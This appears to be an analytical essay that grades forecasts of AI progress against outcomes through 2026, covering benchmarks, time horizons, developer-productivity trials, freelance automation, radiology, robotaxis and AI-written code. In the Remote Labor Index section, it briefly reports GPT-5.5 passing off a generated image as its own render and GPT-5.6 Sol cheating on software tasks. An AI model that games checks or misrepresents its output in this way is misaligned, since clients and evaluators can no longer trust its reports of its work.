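| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
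| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $105 billion by August 2026 |

On the two benchmarks, Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel but still more than a year too slow. The AI Digest respondents did better with less information. Around the turn of 2025, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by that December, a higher score than Todd expected a year later. Todd did better on time horizons. His forecast of six hours at 80% by the end of 2026 is within reach of the latest models, and three of his five panel forecasts fell within his ranges. Only his revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of the year, may prove too high. Revenue would have to double again from August's level in under five months, a slightly slower pace than over the spring and summer.

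Todd blames two errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between it and the old trend, but progress stayed on the faster one. Forecasting the midpoint was a reasonable way to handle two possibilities, but the midpoint was a rate that neither trend supported.

His other error was to compare gains in scores by percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4%, he notes, is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. This rule works only for low scores, and the log-odds described earlier make gains comparable at higher ones. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

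In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd is not a neutral judge of his own forecasts, but the panel's published medians support the part of his ranking that can be checked against them.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

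On January 14, 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the record 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In a second post on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

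She had used the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and had raised the result because growth might have sped up, the same compromise Todd made. For a year after Opus 4.5's release, a seven-month doubling time gives 16 hours and a 3.6-month doubling time gives 49, so her forecast of 24 lies between them. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about one working week, or 40 hours, is much closer to the faster trend, although METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

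Her revision overcorrected. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the current rate, so her February guess will probably prove too high unless one of the newest models does far better. After giving too little weight to two years of fast growth in her first forecast, she gave a lot of weight to one impressive model in the second. She had other reasons too. Of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. She also thought that long projects break down into short ones more easily than short tasks do. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might continue almost indefinitely with others to manage and check it, and horizons would start to grow faster than exponentially. The November data do not yet show such growth.

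Cotra made an arithmetic error in another 2026 forecast. Her median for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, which she called roughly a fivefold increase on $30.5 billion. It is a 3.6-fold increase, and fivefold growth would give about $152 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached her median by August.

She also listed tasks she thought AIs would probably still fail at the end of the year. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. She did not base the list on a trend, and she expected about one in five of its entries to be wrong.

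### A straight line that came true

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a trend line to estimate when language models would match superforecasters. It used Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The best model in the sample, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and superforecasters scored 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which put the estimated tie in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

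AI models tied with superforecasters in about July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, also reports a near tie in a separate contest. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within what chance could produce, compared with 20 points in the spring of 2025. The professionals still took the top four places on the individual leaderboard, so the best human forecasters may remain ahead.

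### The case against following the line

These results may make following the trend look better than it is because of who took part. The AI Digest recruited its forecasters from readers already interested in fast AI progress, and progress was fast in 2025. A crowd that generally expected too much would have scored well that year without any skill at extrapolation. Two findings count against this explanation: people with long timelines scored just as well, and the crowd was cautious about revenue. Superforecasters may have the opposite bias, since people who expect little change often do well on geopolitical questions.

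The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Researchers publish a benchmark while AIs still do badly on it and drop it once AIs do well, so it is in use during the years when scores climb fastest. FrontierMath went from 2% to 94% in less than two years. People who expect steep rises will do well in a survey that asks about five such benchmarks. The same survey also asked about the share of Americans who see technology as the country's main problem, which had barely moved. Forecasters expected it to more than quadruple, and predicting no change would have cut the error by a factor of eight. A benchmark can also change while people are forecasting it. In July 2025 OSWorld's developers altered most of its tasks, so scores from before and after then are not strictly comparable.

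A good one-year record may not carry over to longer forecasts either. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk, so the results so far don't help much in deciding whose forecasts for 2040 to trust.

Trends also end. OpenAI's 2018 trend line for training compute stopped holding almost immediately, and the trend in Brier scores can't last, because at 0.016 a year it would reach a perfect score about five years after the tie. But the people who successfully adjusted a trend could calculate its limit. Carey, for example, showed in 2018 that a training run would soon cost more than any company could pay. The low forecasts for Cybench were based on a feeling that the test was hard and a guess about what companies would publish, neither of which indicated when progress would slow.

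You and Bye make a calculation like Carey's for revenue. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep tripling their revenue, it will match the size of the world economy in about six years, so growth must slow before then or AI must transform the economy. They add that growth could slow sooner if demand for coding agents turns out to be a single surge, like the one that followed ChatGPT. The six-year limit is too distant to improve a forecast for 2027, and nobody knows when the surge might end. Revenue took about four months to double after March, up from roughly three before, but You and Bye warn that the dates and figures behind those doublings are too uncertain to take literally.

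## Does a higher test score mean the AI can do the real work?

Forecasters predicted most of the 2025 benchmark scores well, but a score helps a forecast only if it shows what an AI can do at work. Two people can agree on how fast test scores will rise and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, if one thinks the tests reveal little about real jobs. Epoch AI illustrates this with Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. RE-Bench, for example, tests AI on tidy research problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

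Forecasters who ignore this difference set the threshold too low and predict a date that is too early, while those who exaggerate it predict a date that is too late. Forecasters have made both errors since 2024.

### Why an eight-hour horizon is not an eight-hour job

METR gives three reasons why an AI with an eight-hour time horizon could not automate all jobs. The first is that METR measures how long a task takes someone new to the project, and someone who has worked on it for years might need far less time. METR's own maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than its hired engineers, and at those speeds a newcomer's eight hours of work would take about half an hour to an hour and a half.

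The second reason is that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so an AI that can handle a week of programming might manage only a few minutes of another kind of work.

Third, most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found in its original paper that AIs did worse on its messier tasks.

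### When people judge the whole result

To measure how much difference automatic scoring makes, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The issues had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, close to what its time horizon of about an hour would suggest.

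METR's staff then read 15 of the solutions the way a project's reviewer would, and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. None of those four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. By METR's own very rough estimate, a person would need 26 minutes to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original work had taken. So a strict reviewer would score these four at zero, although they might have saved a maintainer a good part of the work.

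In a larger comparison, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark to review 296 fixes by five AIs, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. But reviewers are inconsistent, and these maintainers also rejected 32% of a sample of human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR therefore expressed each AI's result as a share of the human acceptance rate. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points lower than the scores from the automated tests.

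Code quality was a common reason for rejection, but some fixes broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the automatic tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted only slightly more of its work. Many of its fixes now passed the tests but were rejected for code quality instead.

METR warns against treating the gap as a fundamental limit. The AIs had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a fix after review, and better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every fix that failed the tests. It checked 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected a good fix. OpenAI's audit suggests that such errors are more common, which would make the true gap somewhat smaller.

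If maintainers accept only half of the work that passes the tests, an AI's success rate at its 50% time horizon falls to 25%. Under METR's time-horizon formula, with the slope measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the AI would reach 50% acceptance only on tasks about one-sixth as long. If time horizons double every 4.5 months, a forecaster who counts all work that passes the tests as finished will therefore predict dates about a year too early.

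That delay stays the same only if accepted work improves as fast as test scores. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was only marginally significant. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, which could easily be noise.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

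AI 2027 relies on uplift, which neither kind of score measures. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that measured it. METR ran the trial from February to June 2025, paying 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large, mature open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average.

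Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, using AI to write more code or split the work into smaller pieces could not by itself improve the result.

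The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI.

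Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects so well that it could help them little. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best. The projects were also large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and depended on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Finally, the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might still speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

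METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table shows each result as uplift, the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Uplift | 95% range of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast, first trial | −39% | 1.64 | |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 | |
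| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Measured, late 2025, returning developers | −18% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Measured, late 2025, new developers | −4% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Kokotajlo took the range of 1.04 to 1.2 for the low end of today's uplift from the last two rows. The intervals in both rows include no effect, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

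By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long each task had taken. Since the missing people and tasks were the ones expected to gain most from AI, METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the trial measured. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

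*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose values that favour a high speed-up and got 20%, compared with 6% in METR's overall estimate. If the 20% figure is roughly right, selection hid much of the gain, but uplift among these developers was still far below a factor of 2.

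### Surveys, lines of code and the pace of new models

Without a reliable trial, researchers have had to rely on weaker evidence, such as developers' own estimates. In the first trial, developers' estimate of the uplift after the work was about 1.5 times the measured figure. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the average uplift of 4 they reported in April 2026 would be 2.7. In Kokotajlo's uplift formula, that correction moves the date for the Automated Coder only about four months later. The larger problem is that nobody knows whether the same factor applies to different people using much better AI.

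Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which METR's first trial gives reason to doubt. Developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, even though they took longer to finish.

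*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports a similar pattern in data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers produced more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than output.

METR has also tried to infer uplift from how quickly a company's models improve. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, it estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress was about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

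Much of the evidence for this uplift estimate comes from tasks with clear answers, like those in benchmarks. The estimate therefore can't settle whether benchmark gains carry over to messier work, because it is open to the same doubt.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on work that clients would pay for. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

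Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the finished job. They score the AI's work 1 if the client would reject it, 2 if it is as good as the professional's and 3 if it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues chose an overall judgement because detailed checklists had failed, particularly in design, where work could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The judges agreed more than 94% of the time.

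In October 2025 the best AI completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 (about 99 projects) and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

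Part of the rise came from the test conditions. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each AI up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second AI that criticised drafts until it approved one or the money ran out. Companies that use AI for real work can do the same, so a forecaster interested in practical ability should count most of this gain, but it would be misleading to credit the whole rise to better models.

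The index also shows how poorly software horizons carry over to other work. With METR's formula, Opus 4.6's slope and a horizon of about a working week, GPT-6 Astra should succeed on about two-thirds of software tasks that take a person as long as the index's median project. It completed only about a fifth of the index's projects. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall as projects got longer. AIs could finish some digital art or coding that takes a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music.

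An automatic judge would have distorted the series. The Center for AI Safety built one from a leading AI and adjusted it to match human ratings of earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, when people had given it 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, when people had given it 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly, so it could still be useful for comparing them. Judging is difficult partly because it requires opening the files and using the software. GPT-5.5 had presented a good-looking picture of a bathroom from an image generator in place of a render of its own crude 3D model, and only someone who inspected the model would notice. Software tests have a related weakness, since models can cheat on them. *AISN #76* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting.

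### Is the gap closing faster than sceptics assumed?

Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasts quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought the survey largely supported him, except on revenue. The Remote Labor Index's 2.5% result also seemed to support him when it came out.

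Anyone who took the 2.5% score in October 2025 to mean that AI would need decades to do such work was wrong about the pace. Just over a year later, the best score was 41.3%, which multiplies the odds of success by 27. Benchmark progress tends to look steady in log-odds, and if the log-odds keep rising at this rate, the best AI would reach 90% around the end of August 2027. The 2.5% is a weak starting point because it rests on only six successes and came from the older test conditions. But if the true starting score under today's conditions was 5%, the date moves only to about November 2027.

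A score of 90% on the index would not mean that AI could replace 90% of remote workers. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client, waiting for results or physical work, and the final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Every brief also contains enough information to complete the job, so the index does not test whether AI can find out what the client wants, which employees often have to do.

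### A gap that was assumed too wide

In mathematics, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected it soon, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

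In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The researchers had expected to wait about 29 years, but they waited less than two.

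Todd gives two reasons his forecast was wrong. He did not expect AIs to reach the top of FrontierMath so quickly, which is an error about the curve. He also thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as FrontierMath requires, and having new insights. This is an error about the threshold, which better forecasts of the score would not have corrected. FrontierMath scores reached 94% by September 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November, so the gap turned out to be very small.

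The survey's median can't be split in the same way, because it doesn't show whether the researchers expected slow progress on tests or a wide gap between tests and discovery. Either way, the FrontierMath score gave more warning than their forecast. The best AI score rose from 2% to about 25% in the month of the survey.

### How large a correction the evidence supports

Caution about benchmarks has been most useful for judging claims about what AI can do now. In August 2025, when the leading models scored 70 to 75% on SWE-bench Verified, METR doubted that they could fully resolve 75% of real problems, and the maintainers' reviews later supported that view. The experts who expected AI to save programmers nearly 40% of their time would also have made better predictions if they had discounted the test scores.

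Caution has made forecasts worse when people assumed, without measuring the gap, that it would take decades to close. The sixfold difference in task length between passing tests and satisfying maintainers would take about a year to close at 4.5 months per doubling. Lifland made a larger allowance when he raised his threshold from six months of work to ten years, partly because METR's tasks are too tidy. That 20-fold increase delays his date by 19 months. It was not obviously excessive, because it also had to cover context and teamwork, which the maintainers' reviews did not measure. No measurement has come close to showing a gap that would justify an allowance of 30 years.

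The right allowance also depends on how people check the work. A formal proof faces the same kind of automatic check in a journal as on a test, which may be why AIs moved so quickly from mathematics benchmarks to mathematical discoveries. Freelance clients judge the work themselves, and AIs started much further behind there. There is least evidence about open-ended research on AI itself, such as designing new evaluations, which AIs failed to do in METR's November update. The leap to superintelligence in AI 2027 depends on AIs becoming good at that kind of research.

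## How do adoption and supply limits upset forecasts?

An AI that can do a job in a test has little effect until someone buys it, regulators allow it, insurers cover its mistakes and data centres have room to run it. Forecasters who extend a measured trend often leave out these steps because benchmarks don't measure them. Three well-known forecasts went wrong this way, although the technical premise of each was at least partly right.

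### Why radiologists' numbers kept rising

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do their tasks better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about the software from his advice about training. The advice follows from the prediction only if reading scans is the whole job, the number of scans stays the same and hospitals are allowed to use the software without a radiologist.

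The prediction was partly right. CheXNet, a 2017 model, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models. But Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that most of them look for one finding in one type of image. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the total but cover only a minority of scans. A model's accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points at hospitals that didn't supply its training data.

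Earlier mammogram software did well in trials but badly in clinics. By 2010 it was used alongside a doctor to read about 74% of US mammograms, partly because Medicare, the public insurer for older people, had paid radiologists $7 extra to use it. Clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. Newer AI has done better. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it.

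Meanwhile, the number of radiologists in the US grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to data cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that the radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, teaching, and talking to doctors and patients. If software had taken over all the reading, a hospital could have handled the same scans with 36% fewer radiologists. But if the other work grew in line with the number of scans, a 56% rise in scans would have brought the number of radiologists back to where it started. Scans per insured American did rise by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital images and results came back sooner.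 Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

This calculation is sensitive to the 36% figure. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. If reading takes 90% of their time, the number of scans would have to rise tenfold to keep them all in work.

Rules and liability also protect radiologists' jobs. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece that disagrees with him. If Katz is right, the software has largely caught up with Hinton's prediction, and the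 rules account for much of the remaining gap between that prediction and actual employment.

*AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes iKang, a Chinese chain of more than 150 preventive-medicine clinics that interprets 7 to 8 million images a year. iKang now uses AI for the first reading and employs fewer radiologists. Its work is mostly routine screening, so reading images probably takes up more of a radiologist's job there than in a hospital. By contrast, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, increased its radiology staff by 55% over the past decade.

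Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis and that he expects radiologists to work with AI. AI Forecast Ledger grades his forecast as missed because the number of radiologists rose, but that number is better evidence about his advice than about his prediction. His prediction about image analysis was about right for narrow tests but too early for ordinary hospital work.

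### Driverless cars

Forecasts for driverless cars in the 2010s came mostly from the companies building them. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford planned to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

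Brin's date was the closest. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after his deadline. By September 2026 it served 14 cities, as Compton reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Ford closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

These forecasters assumed that a car able to drive itself in one place was nearly ready for use everywhere. In practice, Waymo opens each city in stages. It started service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa earlier in 2026, admitted riders gradually, and let anyone book from October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Its expansion has sped up, and later that month it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas in about a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5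 cities* (2026).

Regulators can also stop a whole fleet after one accident, which they can't do with human drivers. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the business at the end of 2024.

Waymo's driverless service is still small. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, or about one ride for every 25 residents. Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, a cost that no driving test would reveal.

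Adoption explains only part of the delay, because the forecasters also set the technical threshold too low. A driverless car has to cope with very rare situations, so one that handles 99% of trips still needs someone at the wheel.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, but programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

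He did not say whose code he meant. The latest date he gave for reaching 90% was September 2025. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide share of merged code, meaning code accepted into a shared project, at about 50%.

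Claude's share of Anthropic's production code rose above 80% in May 2026, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written*. Anthropic disclosed a share of more than 90% for September in a stock-market filing, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If the two measures are comparable, Anthropic crossed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, or 8 to 12 months after Amodei's latest date. Redwood Research had guessed 9 to 15 months, which was a little too early.

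AI writes a smaller share of the code at other companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, as The Decoder reports in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* covers developers at more than 400 companies, who estimate how much of their own code AI writes. RedMonk, a software analyst firm, counted machine-authored changes in 15 open-source projects that much other software depends on.

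| Whose code | Date | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, outside estimate |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged production code |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to its code base |
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code that engineers approved |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | The same |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | The same |
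| Companies surveyed by DX | Late 2025 | 24% | Developers' own estimates |
| Companies surveyed by DX | Spring 2026 | 52% | The same |
| 15 critical open-source projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% | Changes recorded under a machine's name |

These figures measure different things, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) warns against averaging such numbers into an industry share. Even DX's own figures differ, with 34% for the first quarter of 2026 in its report and 27.4% in its newsletter, *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). RedMonk's count is a lower bound, because a programmer can submit AI-written code under their own name.

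The series still allow a rough estimate of when the others will reach 90%. Google's three figures, 25%, 50% and 75%, are odds of 1 to 3, 1 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the odds tripled at each step. Tripling them again gives 9 to 1, or 90%. The first step took about a year and the second about six months. If the next takes between six months and a year, Google will reach 90% between late 2026 and the spring of 2027. The odds in DX's survey rose 3.4-fold in half a year. At that rate, the average company would reach 90% around March 2027, a year and a half after the latest date in Amodei's forecast.

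Amodei was therefore wrong partly because he treated one firm as typical. Anthropic sells a leading coding tool, and its engineers are among the first to use each new version. The DX average reached about 50% roughly seven months after Anthropic did. That lag is short, but companies that pay to measure their developers' AI use may adopt it faster than most.

One engineer's experience can be an even more misleading guide to adoption than one company's. Nolan reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026) that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had not written any code himself for over two months.

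### From more code to more software

The 90% figure is also a poor measure of output. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company with 90% AI-written code would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to write code of little value. By Anthropic's own measure, which Reuters describes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), Claude "led" only 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026.

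In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much each measure rose for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

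| Measure | Multiple of its level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

They attribute the shrinking gains to people, who still have to review the code and decide what to release. Their model measures how easily AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage, and they estimate this elasticity of substitution at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage, if the amount of code rises to X times its old level while human effort stays the same, output rises to

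Y = (a × X^(−3) + 1 − a)^(−1/3)

where a is the weight of code in the result. With equal weights, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. A forecaster who extended the series for commits would expect far more new software than people can release.

This ceiling holds only while people do the later steps. Amodei expects AI to take over each of those steps eventually, and the 2026 tools already do more than write code. Demirer and colleagues also could not observe software that companies use only internally, and developers who adopt new tools early may differ from those who don't. But the consumer data also suggest a ceiling. The number of new apps rose on three of the four large app marketplaces in the study and changed little on the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not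 rise on any of them.

### Will diffusion take decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which had enormous effects, but only after a long time. They distinguish inventing a method, building products from it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step takes longest, especially where mistakes can kill people. Electric motors hardly affected measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to rebuild their factories and retrain their workers.

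Their opponents, such as Todd, point to the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which by the summer of 2026 had already exceeded superforecasters' predictions for the end of the year. Customers don't usually spend so much on a product they aren't using, although some may be buying it in the hope of later gains.

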